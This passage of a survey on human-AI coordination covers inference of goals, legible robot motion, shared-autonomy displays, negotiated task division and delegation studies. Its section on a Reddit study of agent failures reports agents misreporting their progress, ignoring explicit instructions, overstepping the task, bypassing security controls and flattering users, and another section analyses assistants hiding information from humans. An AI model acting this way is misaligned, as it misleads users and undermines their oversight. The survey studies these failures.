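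When the human is teaching, a pragmatic assistant does at least as well as a literal one, because it is a best response to a teaching human. A literal assistant does at least as well when the human teaches as when they don't, because the human chooses how to teach with a literal assistant in mind. When the human isn't teaching, a literal assistant does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is a best response to that human. Wrongly assuming that the human isn't teaching therefore turns out no worse than wrongly assuming that they are, so if the assistant is going to be wrong, it is safer to assume that people aren't teaching.

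In the block example, pragmatic inference is better on average only if more than half of people teach. If the assistant started with a correct probability of 0.01 that the person wants the wide shape, more than 98% of people would have to teach, because nearly everyone who built beside without teaching would want the tall shape.

Milli and Dragan also tested both assistants on the coloured-tile data collected by Ho and colleagues. The pragmatic assistant identified the rewards less accurately than the literal one when people were only doing the task. It did no better than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, although it had done better with simulated teachers. The teaching model fitted only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations, that mixture lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90%, too small a drop to explain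 the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

One possible remedy is to let the assistant estimate how much each person is teaching. Milli and Dragan tried this with a mixed model, which predicted people's movements much better but didn't improve the assistant's inferences about the rewards. A model can score well by predicting actions that already make the goal obvious, even if it predicts ambiguous actions poorly.

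The assistant also can't always rely on the cue that observers used in the experiments by Royka and colleagues, which was movement that made little sense as ordinary work. In the games covered by the one-round theorem, the human can signal without working less efficiently, so a signal can look exactly like efficient work.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic inference has an advantage even when the assistant's model of the human is wrong, because it makes the assistant respond more strongly to the human's actions. A human working with the literal assistant cannot get the wide shape, whatever they do. The pragmatic assistant lets them get any of the shapes, so if they get the wrong one, they can try a different first block next time.

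This responsiveness is most valuable when the assistant starts with a mistaken belief. Suppose it still starts at 0.2, but people want the wide shape half the time. Even if nobody teaches, the pragmatic assistant earns 1.5 on average and the literal one earns 1. The pragmatic assistant is better in this case whenever people want the wide shape more than a third of the time.

The ranking and the inference ceiling both follow from the mathematics, so neither is in dispute. Studies with people are needed to find out how many signal without being told to, whether the others learn to after the assistant makes a mistake, and how often assistants start with badly mistaken beliefs. The tile experiment can't answer these questions, because the researchers told participants to teach another person and gave them no feedback. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation. A better test would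 have people build shapes with each assistant over many rounds, without being told to teach.

For now, literal inference looks safer when a person will use the assistant only once and the assistant has good evidence about what people usually want. The case for pragmatic inference is stronger when the same person will use the assistant repeatedly, or when the assistant's starting belief about what people want is unreliable.

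### Assisting someone who is still learning what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still finding out what they like. In the work discussed so far, the human already knew the goal and only had to reveal it.

Suppose a person has moved to a new town and is trying out four cafés. Each day the person suggests a café, and the assistant orders from that one or a different one. The person finds out whether the meal was good, but the assistant sees only the suggestions.

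One simple strategy for the human is to suggest the same café again after a good meal and switch to another at random after a bad one. Without an assistant, someone who follows this strategy never settles on the best café, because a single bad meal there makes them switch. But an assistant can infer from each suggestion whether the previous meal was good, because the human suggests yesterday's café again only if it was. The assistant can then reconstruct the whole record of good and bad meals and use the best known method to choose the next café.

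Chan and colleagues simulated this with four options and 50 rounds. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. The simple strategy earned 3.75 more reward with an assistant trained to help it, and its average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

Another strategy tested was Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. It works much better for a human learning alone over a long period, since it eventually settles on the best option. But assistance raised its reward by only 0.60, partly because the random choices make it harder for the assistant to work out what the human has learned. Across 12 strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the human's early suggestions carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

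Chan and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the human must communicate. To pick the best of 16 options with an error rate of at most 10%, the assistant needs at least 0.9 × log₂ 16 − 1 = 2.6 bits of information from the human's suggestions. If the human reveals less than this, the assistant can't achieve that error rate, however much the human has learned.

The simple strategy does so well partly because the assistant can learn from a bad suggestion without following it. When Chan and colleagues let the human's choices take effect directly, the simple strategy became less attractive, although humans whose strategies revealed more were still easier to assist.

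The assistant also needs the right model of how the human learns. In one set of simulations, the human usually chose the option with the best record so far and occasionally chose at random. An assistant trained for this strategy raised the human's reward by 2.13, while one that assumed the human already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated humans and left open which strategies real people use.

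## How the assistant's actions and displays signal its intentions

The human also has to predict what the assistant will do. In the dinner game, someone who sees the assistant pick up the knife can start washing, but this helps only if they see it before starting a job themselves. An assistant can give people this information sooner by moving in a way that makes its plan obvious, or by showing its plans or beliefs on a display.

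### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a robot is about to take either a cup or a jar from a table, and a person will take the other. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of robot motion that other researchers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.

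The most predictable path maximises P(path | goal), while the most legible path maximises P(goal | path so far). Bayes' rule connects the two, but applying it requires a model of the observer. In the version that *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses, the observer expects short paths, so

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra length) × P(goal).

The extra length is how much longer the whole path would be than the direct route if the robot now went straight to that goal.

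Let the cup and the jar stand 20 cm apart, with the robot's hand starting 60 cm in front of the point midway between them. The robot wants the cup, which is on the right, and the observer initially thinks both objects are equally likely. If we count every 5 cm of extra length as one unit, the observer's belief once the hand has moved 30 cm forward is as follows:

| Path to the cup | Total length | Extra length if the goal is the cup | Extra length if the goal is the jar | Belief in the cup |
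|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60.8 cm | 0 cm | 3.1 cm | 65% |
| Bends out 15 cm to the right | 64.0 cm | 3.1 cm | 11.8 cm | 85% |
| Bends out 45 cm to the right | 100.2 cm | 39.4 cm | 55.9 cm | 96% |

The straight path is the most predictable, but a slightly bent one is more legible. A person who starts moving once they are 80% sure where the robot's hand is going has to watch it travel 44 cm on the straight path and only 29 cm on the bent one. At 10 cm per second, the bend lets the person start about 1.5 seconds sooner and adds 0.3 seconds to the robot's motion. If nobody is waiting to find out where the hand is going, the bend only slows the robot down.

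If the objects stood at opposite ends of the table, the straight path would also be the most legible, because a robot reaching for the jar would never start towards the cup.

The 45 cm detour is the clearest signal of the three by this formula, but it would look very odd. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path. In their studies, exaggeration within the limit made the goal easier to infer, while motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident. One likely reason is that the formula compares only the cup and the jar, whereas a person who sees the hand swing far to one side may think of other explanations.

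The observer in this model interprets the movement literally, as an ordinary attempt to reach something, so the signal doesn't depend on pragmatic inference. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found evidence that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical collaboration task and made people trust the robot more and feel more comfortable.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends legibility from single movements to whole plans, where the order of jobs can also signal intentions. In the sandwich-or-soup game, an assistant that has concluded that the human wants soup could show this by preparing a tomato first. But if the conclusion is wrong, the tomato spoils the sandwich. Starting with the meat would have been safe, but it wouldn't have shown the human what the assistant had concluded. The most informative action is often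 one that suits only a single goal, so it also does more harm if the assistant is wrong about the goal.

### Showing the part of the plan that the human needs

A signal can be clear without conveying what its recipient needs to know. When two people meet in a corridor, both need to know on which side they will pass, but neither cares much where the other is ultimately going.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each person walked back and forth, putting stickers on a board at either end, while a robot kept coming the other way. The robot used five control methods in turn, and people rated it on nine-point scales:

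| What the robot's motion signalled | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, choosing the one the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, fixed at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Signalling the destination came last on both ratings, although its differences from signalling nothing were not statistically significant. People changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side methods than with the other two. The random-side signal was clear, but people rated that method less competent than the two that responded to where the person was walking. This fits the dinner game, where announcing "I'll chop" is much less useful if the human is already chopping.

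It is less certain that the signals themselves caused these benefits. Goyal and colleagues also asked people how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and the answers didn't differ significantly between methods. The question may not have suited signals about which side to pass on. But the two best-rated methods also tended to keep the robot out of people's way, which would help even someone who learned nothing from its movement. In a second study, with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

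Displays can show things that a robot's movement can't. For example, augmented-reality headsets can draw a robot's future path in the air so that people can plan around it, as *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) reports an assembly experiment in which 41 people worked with markers showing how far to each side a robot could see. Without such help, people may ask a robot to fetch something outside its field of view. One of the designs that made people's judgments more accurate gave the robot deeper eye sockets. Displays of this kind help people decide which jobs to give the robot, though they don't show what it intends to do.

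### Showing what the assistant has inferred

An assistant that is still inferring the human's goal can show its current guess. The human can then correct a wrong guess early, or stop working on something the assistant has already understood.

Researchers have tested how an assistant's actions signal its intentions in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the target and adds its own movement. The arms are meant for people with motor impairments, for whom steering can be tiring. If a fork and a spoon lie close together, the robot's help looks the same whichever one it has inferred, so the user keeps steering in case the robot has inferred the wrong one.

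*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose movement reveals which target the robot has inferred the user wants. At each moment, the robot scores possible movements by how much closer they bring the arm to the inferred target and by how much better they fit that target than the next most plausible one. In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two neighbouring targets, and the program paused halfway to ask them which one the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is about chance, 96% with moderately legible assistance, and 99% with highly legible assistance.

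In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible movement reduced their joystick input by 27% but made each reach take 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Some people in the simulation found the highest legibility setting too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Its error would be easier to see but harder to override, because the robot takes more control as its confidence rises.

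### People change their inputs when they can see the robot's guess

A display also changes what the human's next action means. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how people responded when a robot displayed the probability it gave to each target. Online, 25 people watched the start of a robot arm's movement in five layouts of three objects and chose whether to steer the arm or let it continue. In person, 10 people steered a real arm in three layouts. Everyone saw each layout once with the display and once without.

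In both studies, people steered less when they could see the robot's belief, and the in-person group preferred having the display. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let go when the robot is right and intervene more when it is wrong. They report comparisons of total input, which support the first claim better than the second.

Suppose that users can't see what the robot believes, so 30% of them let go of the joystick at a given moment whatever it believes. Letting go is then no evidence of what they want. If the robot displays "fork: 60%", perhaps 70% of those who want the fork will let go, but only 10% of those who want something else. Letting go should then raise the robot's belief in the fork from 60% to 91%. This inference would be a mistake if the user let go because they looked away.

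Hoegerman and colleagues built the change into the robot's human model. In the standard model, the cost of a joystick input is

change in distance to the goal + effort,

and people choose inputs with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). With a display, the new model multiplies the effort by b(θ), the robot's displayed belief in that goal. People therefore put more work into steering towards a goal the robot has overlooked than towards one it has already recognised.

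Suppose β = 1 and the display shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon. The user pushes the arm one unit closer to the spoon without changing its distance to the fork.

| Human model | Cost if the user wants the spoon | Cost if the user wants the fork | New belief in the spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the display | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 40% |
| Allows for the display | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 55% |

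A robot that ignores its own display still rates the fork as the more likely goal and keeps helping the user towards it. A robot that takes its display into account treats the user's push as an objection to what it has just shown and switches to the spoon.

In a final study, 12 people used the arm in a kitchen to season food, move a drink and fetch cutlery. They tried ordinary assistance without a display, the same assistance with a display, and a display combined with the new model. They gave the least input with the combination in all three tasks, and rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The new system also took a growing share of control whenever the user let go, so its better inferences may not explain all of the improvement. The in-person participants all came from one university community, and people who depend on such an arm every day might respond differently.

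### When an assistant gains by restricting what the human sees

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an assistant with the same goal as the human will sometimes show the human less than it could. They study assistance games in which each party may see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information.

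In the main example, a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Only some are compatible with the machine's other software, and only the assistant can see which. The assistant can hide versions from the list but can't send a message. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a programmer who picks from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, the programmer always succeeds.

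The assistant has a reason to hide versions here because it knows something the human doesn't and has no other way to share it. When the assistant has no private information, there is always a best policy pair in which it hides nothing. In another example, an installation works half the time, but neither party can see whether it has worked. Running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't, so a human who can't tell should not run it. If the assistant turns on error logging, the human can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5.

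A programmer who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues use this to reconcile hiding versions with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never hurts a person who uses it well. They judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action, and prove that some optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant always avoids interference in this broader sense. A programmer who doesn't know about the filter will still install the right version, but may wrongly conclude that the others aren't available.

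The programmer in this example is already playing optimally, so better human play can't remove the incentive, but giving the assistant a way to communicate with the programmer can. If the assistant could mark three versions as incompatible, it could leave them all on the list.

A different incentive arises when the assistant wants to learn the human's preferences. Suppose a human has to choose between a computer with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor, both built for ordinary processing. Getting the brand they prefer is worth 1 to the human. Later, the assistant will choose a computer for another job, and getting the type the human prefers, ordinary or graphics processing, is worth 10. The assistant doesn't know either preference. It can make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and see whether the human picks it.

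If all the preferences are equally likely, the average rewards are:

| What they do | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the true list, and the human picks the preferred brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true list, and the human uses the choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true list, and the human also states the preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

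In the third row, the human picks the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary", whatever their brands. This is the optimal strategy without a channel. It removes the reason for the disguise because the human's choice already conveys the information. But both parties must agree on the code beforehand, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. A channel from the human to the assistant needs no such code and earns more reward, because the human can state one preference and act on the other. A channel only from the assistant to the human would not be enough, because the human has the information that the assistant lacks.

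Human error can give an assistant a reason to show people less information, even when neither party has private information. Suppose one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the model's rationality parameter β set to 1, people get an average value of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because the summary hides the cases where the difference is small. The gain is tiny and depends on this particular model of error, which leaves out the time it takes to read a manual.

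Hiding things also has a drawback when the human knows something the assistant doesn't. In simulations by Emmons and colleagues, a human chose one of five products, each with one quality that only the human could see and another that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more the assistant knew, the more products it could usefully hide before the loss of the human's information outweighed the benefit. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide all but one product.

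The proofs about channels assume that messages take no time or effort to send or read, and that the other party understands them. Real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even where an assistant can send text.

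## Agreeing on the division of work in words

In the dinner game, the human can prevent a clash by saying "I'll chop, you wash" before either party starts. This assigns both jobs without the human having to use up an action or hope that the assistant reads a movement correctly. Words can also cover things a movement can't show, such as what to do if the rice burns or which decisions the human wants to keep.

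The assistant has good reason to believe the sentence. The two share a reward, so the human gains nothing by lying, and if the assistant does wash, chopping is the human's best response. A misunderstanding is the more likely problem. Suppose the assistant mishears with probability e, and that when it does, it starts on the same job as the human and the pair earns nothing. The pair then earns 10(1 − e) on average, which is better than the 6 they would get if the assistant laid the table, as long as e is below 0.4.

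Talking can also recreate the coordination problem. Suppose both arrangements earn 10, and the two parties each propose one at random at the same moment. Their proposals conflict half the time. If they try again after every conflict, they have a one in eight chance of still disagreeing after three rounds. A rule that the human's proposal wins would settle any conflict immediately, but both parties would have to know the rule already.

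Even a clear agreement can fail if it gives a job to someone who can't or doesn't want to do it, or if either party does something other than what it agreed to.

### Negotiating each job

*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system that lets a person and a household robot discuss who does each step of a task. Either can start the conversation, make a proposal or turn one down.

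MICoBot makes decisions at three levels. At the top, a language model (GPT-4o) reads what the human has said and writes a short program that sets the strategy, such as asking for help or offering to split a job. If the human has said "I'll do the ribbon", the program treats that as a constraint. The middle level runs the program, compares ways to divide the remaining steps, and picks the next action. The bottom level moves the robot or puts a request into words.

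The middle level compares two costs for each step:

robot's cost = robot's expected time, with a failure counted as the full time limit

human's cost = α × human's time / p

Here α is the weight of a second of human work relative to a second of robot work, and p is the estimated probability that the human will agree to help. Suppose the robot takes 60 seconds to fetch some scissors but fails a quarter of the time, and the time limit is 180 seconds. Its expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 180 = 90 seconds. The human would need 10 seconds. With α = 5 and p = 0.8, the human's adjusted time is 5 × 10 / 0.8 = 62.5 seconds, so the robot asks for help. If the human then mentions being busy and p falls to 0.4, the adjusted time rises to 125 seconds and the robot fetches the scissors itself.

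A language model estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far. A language model also estimates how long each job would take a person, and the system adds walking time. If the human asks for something the robot can't do, the planner drops that request and the robot explains why.

This formula works only if the time limit is long. With a limit of 180 seconds, a job that the robot can never do has a cost of 180, while the human's cost at p = 0.2 is 250, so the formula alone would give the robot an impossible job because the human seemed unwilling.

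Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people in a mock apartment. Each person worked on one of three tasks: opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, assembling a toy car, or packing a gift box. They sat on a couch, where they could do their own work, and helped as much or as little as they liked. Everyone did the task once with MICoBot and once with a robot that used only a language model to divide the work.

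| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
| Steps done by the human | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per session | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Discussion raised the share of requests that people accepted from 55% to 86% with MICoBot, and from 70% to 75% with the language model alone. In one session, a participant told the robot to open the package itself. The robot replied that it couldn't cut the package open but could bring the scissors, and the participant agreed to do the cutting.

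Better conversation explains only part of the difference in success. The language model working alone had a list of the robot's skills but no estimate of how reliable they were, so it often assigned or promised work that the robot couldn't do. MICoBot had learned the robot's limits in simulation. On the package task, which needs the human for only one step, MICoBot succeeded 100% of the time and the language model alone 83%. On each of the other tasks, the rates were 67% and 0%.

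Simulations with an artificial human isolate the effect of dialogue better. Performance dropped sharply when only the human could start a conversation, because the robot couldn't ask for help. It dropped slightly when only the robot could start one.

MICoBot can negotiate only over steps already in its plan. While packing a gift box, one participant wanted to flatten the tissue paper and asked the robot to lift a toy car out of the way. The robot instead asked for help with the lid, and then started talking about the ribbons.

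### When the user holds some of the controls

Sometimes nobody needs to negotiate who does what, because each party controls things the other can't. In this kind of dual control, the difficulty is getting the other party to do the right thing at the right time.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on simulated calls to a phone company's support line. A customer might have no mobile data because roaming is off in the company's records and the phone is in airplane mode. Only the assistant can change the records and only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the assistant has to find the fault by asking questions and then talk the customer through part of the repair.

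GPT-4.1 played the customer, using 30 functions that read or changed the settings of a simulated phone. Each model attempted each of the 114 problems four times. To separate coordination from technical skill, Barres and colleagues also ran the test without a customer, giving the assistant control of both the records and the phone.

When it had to work through a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems, 18 percentage points fewer than it solved alone. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, solved 42%, a drop of 25 points. Both models therefore solved about a third fewer problems with a customer than alone.

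Poor coordination was only one cause. An assistant working alone also received a written summary of the fault and of what would count as fixing it, which customers don't provide. The simulated customer sometimes made mistakes too, and in three of 50 conversations checked, it made the problem impossible to solve.

Newer models have surpassed those scores. The *Tau2 Telecom* page of LLM Stats, a score-tracking site, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. A model that succeeds 99.3% of the time with a customer could do at most 0.7 points better alone, so the gap has nearly closed on this test. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test, since *τ³-Bench*, a 2026 update by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected errors in the original problems.

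The test is also easier than many real calls. The assistant and the customer take turns, so they can't both act at once, and the simulated customer follows instructions instead of making plans. Some simulated customers were anxious and knew little about phones, and the 2025 models did worse with them. But Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't properly capture how differently an expert and a novice may picture the problem.

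Speech adds further difficulties. In Sierra's tests for the 2026 update, voice assistants completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Text assistants completed about 85% if they reasoned before replying and 54% if they didn't. In one typical failure, the customer says "yes" to confirm a cancellation, but noise drowns it out and the assistant keeps asking.

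### One handover, step by step

In both studies, the human stays involved throughout. People also hand over whole tasks and stop watching, and then the initial agreement has to cover much more.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which AI agents handled tasks in ways users hadn't expected. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 4,367 in which a user described such a case. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The percentages below are shares of those failures.

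Imagine a human who is giving a dinner for ten and asks an assistant with access to their email to "sort out the invitations".

**Proposal.** The request could mean drafting an email, sending it, or also choosing the date. In a useful proposal, the assistant would say which it plans to do: "I'll write to the ten people on your list tonight, and show you the text first." A bad proposal might include building a website for the replies. Plans with unwanted work or other unexpected features made up 1.8% of the failures. One agent kept proposing a new email service for a program that already had one.

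**Acceptance.** If the assistant writes "I can send these tonight" and waits for a go-ahead, but the human takes the message as a promise, nobody sends the invitations. An assistant can also turn down a job it could do, or accept one it can't. In one Reddit post, an agent told the user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. Wrong statements about an agent's own tools made up 3.1% of the failures.

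**Limits of authority.** While checking the guest list, the assistant finds that one guest is vegan. It changes the order with the caterer to help, but the human had asked only for invitations. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of the failures, and consequential steps taken without asking 4.2%. Unnecessary questions made up only 1.2%, although people may be less inclined to post about them.

**Progress reports.** Suppose an assistant reports that it has sent all ten invitations, but one never went out. Relying on the report, the human doesn't phone the tenth guest. False reports of this kind made up 10.3% of the failures. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14.

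The human and the assistant may disagree about when the assistant should hand a task back. For example, the assistant may consider the job finished once it has sent the invitations, while the human expects it to chase the guests who haven't replied. Handing a task back too early made up 4.5% of the failures. The opposite problem, continuing without making progress, was the largest category at 15.4%. One agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

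Clearer wording would help with many of these failures, but not all. In 13.0% of cases the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5% it departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved. In many of these cases, the agent didn't follow an agreement it already had with the user.

### What people report and what they experience

The Reddit figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of the larger communities were about programming. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each person read short stories about five of the 23 failures and said whether each one had happened to them.

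| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounding too certain | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

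Across all 23 categories, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Memory was no better a guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure before reading the stories, and nobody mentioned flattery.

People generally expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the human to step in when something goes wrong. People rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious failures, and the survey's low figures for these two are hard to interpret because some users may have experienced them without finding out.

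People most often said they would change their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they described. When an agent had misreported its work, they were more likely to start checking the results by hand. One programmer had stopped relying on the agent's summaries and now inspected every change before accepting it. Checking by hand removes the danger of a false report, but the human then does some of the work they had handed over.

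### Doing a task, having authority over it and being answerable for it

Handing over a job is different from handing over the decisions that go with it. The assistant that emails the invitations has authority over the date only if the human has allowed it to change the date. The human remains answerable for the result, because guests who turn up on the wrong evening will complain to the human.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation should settle all of this explicitly, along with how the parties will check the work. Applied to the invitations, some of its main proposals would look like this:

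| Question | Proposal | For the invitations |
|---|---|---|
| What may the assistant do? | Standing permission for routine steps that are easy to undo, and temporary permission for riskier ones, with human approval where needed | It may save drafts at any time, but may send only these ten emails, and only tonight |
| What may it pass on to a helper? | Only the permissions that the helper's part requires | A program that checks addresses can read the guest list but can't send email |
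| How will the human follow progress? | Agree beforehand on what to report and how often | A list of sent and returned messages at nine o'clock |
| When is the task finished? | Divide the work until somebody can check each part | Ten messages in the "sent" folder, and an answer recorded for every guest |

The last row would have prevented the argument about chasing replies, because the human would have had to say whether recording them was part of the job. The proposal about progress would be less effective against false reports if the assistant wrote the list itself. The framework therefore also covers checks that don't rely on the assistant's own reports, such as inspecting the files it has changed or asking an independent auditor.

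Permissions can't settle everything in advance. The framework uses an idea from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders that someone carries out without stopping to think. An assistant with permission to email everyone on the guest list might still have reason to ask about a former partner's name on it. Under the framework, assistants should question such requests even when no rule forbids them.

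Agreeing on reports and permissions for one short email would take longer than writing it. The framework does not require such formalities for short, predictable tasks with little at stake.

These are design proposals, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. The MICoBot study supports two of them, matching jobs to each party's abilities and dividing the work again when circumstances change, though only for one robot and three household tasks. The failures that Mittal and colleagues collected show the need for independent checks and limits on authority, but not that the proposed ones would work. Neither study tested temporary permissions or the framework's more ambitious ideas, such as markets where agents bid for tasks and automatically enforced contracts.

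### When people hand over an operation

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found little sign that people without a framework set sensible limits on an assistant, such as letting it look things up but deleting things themselves.

The researchers asked 73 students to carry out 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Each task involved creating, reading, updating or deleting something. Of the students, 23 used only the ordinary menus and forms. Another 25 could also ask a chat assistant, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to do the work. The remaining 25 had the same choice, but the researchers told them to use the assistant as much as possible.

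| Type of task | Average chat messages per task |
|---|---|
| Reading | 0.39 |
| Deleting | 0.39 |
| Creating | 0.35 |
| Updating | 0.25 |

People used the assistant for deletions about as often as for reading, and the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. Differences between people were much larger, accounting for about half the variation in use. Some asked for help with many of the tasks and others with hardly any. Even telling people to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly.

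The experiment may understate how careful people are. The accounts and posts belonged to a website built for the study, so deleting the wrong one would probably have mattered little to the participants. Message counts also don't capture whether people worded deletion requests more carefully or checked the results afterwards. Since everyone did the tasks in the same order, practice or tiredness may have affected some types of task more than others.

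Still, the result is a reason not to rely entirely on the user to set the limits. Dizon and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the assistant, such as showing a change before making it and allowing people to undo it. They also found that delegating saved effort but not time, so measuring only speed would miss the benefit. The group told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for the group without one, but both groups took about the same time.

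### Telling people what the assistant is good at

People may also misjudge what to delegate because they don't know which tasks the assistant does well. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing them this information, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and pick a winner or declare a tie.

Gu's method sorts the requests into 30 types. For each type, it uses the share of comparisons that a model wins as a measure of the model's ability, and the share of ties as a warning that the request may be ambiguous or risky. When a new request comes in, the system shows the user what type it appears to be, and the user can correct this. It then picks the model with the highest share of wins for that type and explains the choice. If ties are common, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that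 checks the answer.

Gu tested whether these types are informative by using them to predict which model would win a comparison and how difficult a request was. Including the types improved both predictions. But the prediction of the winner also used the two finished answers, which nobody has when deciding which model to ask.

The warning based on ties could easily mislead, because a high share of ties may mean that a type of request is easy. If two models both add 17 and 25 correctly, for example, people will call it a tie. The share of wins is limited in a different way, because it compares models only with each other. The best model for a job may still get it wrong half the time, and the human can't tell from the share of wins whether they would do the job better themselves.

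Both of Gu's tests used stored comparisons, so they don't show how people would respond to the cues. An experiment could give the cues to some users and not to others, and count how often each group hands over a task that the assistant gets wrong. Dizon and colleagues' results suggest the experiment should follow the same people across many tasks, since a few habitual delegators could otherwise hide any effect of the cues.

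## Working with people whose habits the assistant has not seen

People can agree on who does the main jobs, but they rarely discuss small habits, such as which way to walk round a kitchen. Two cooks keep out of each other's way if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Either habit is a convention, a regular way of solving a coordination problem that works because both parties expect it. An assistant that has learned one convention may meet a person who follows the other.

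Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without joint practice. Researchers usually test it through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no people, but it doesn't show how well an agent would work with a person.

### How self-play creates private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners. Suppose two copies learn the dinner game, with both arrangements now worth 10. They start by choosing at random. If the first copy chops slightly more often, say 55% of the time, the second earns an average of 5.5 by washing and 4.5 by chopping, so it washes more. That makes chopping even better for the first. The pair soon settles on one arrangement and earns 10 every time, but another training run could just as easily settle on the reverse. If two agents from different runs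 are paired and both have learned to chop, they earn nothing.

The number of possible conventions grows quickly with the size of the task. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the middle of a grid and rewarded them for covering four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990, close to the maximum, with the partners they had trained with, and 77 with agents from other training runs.

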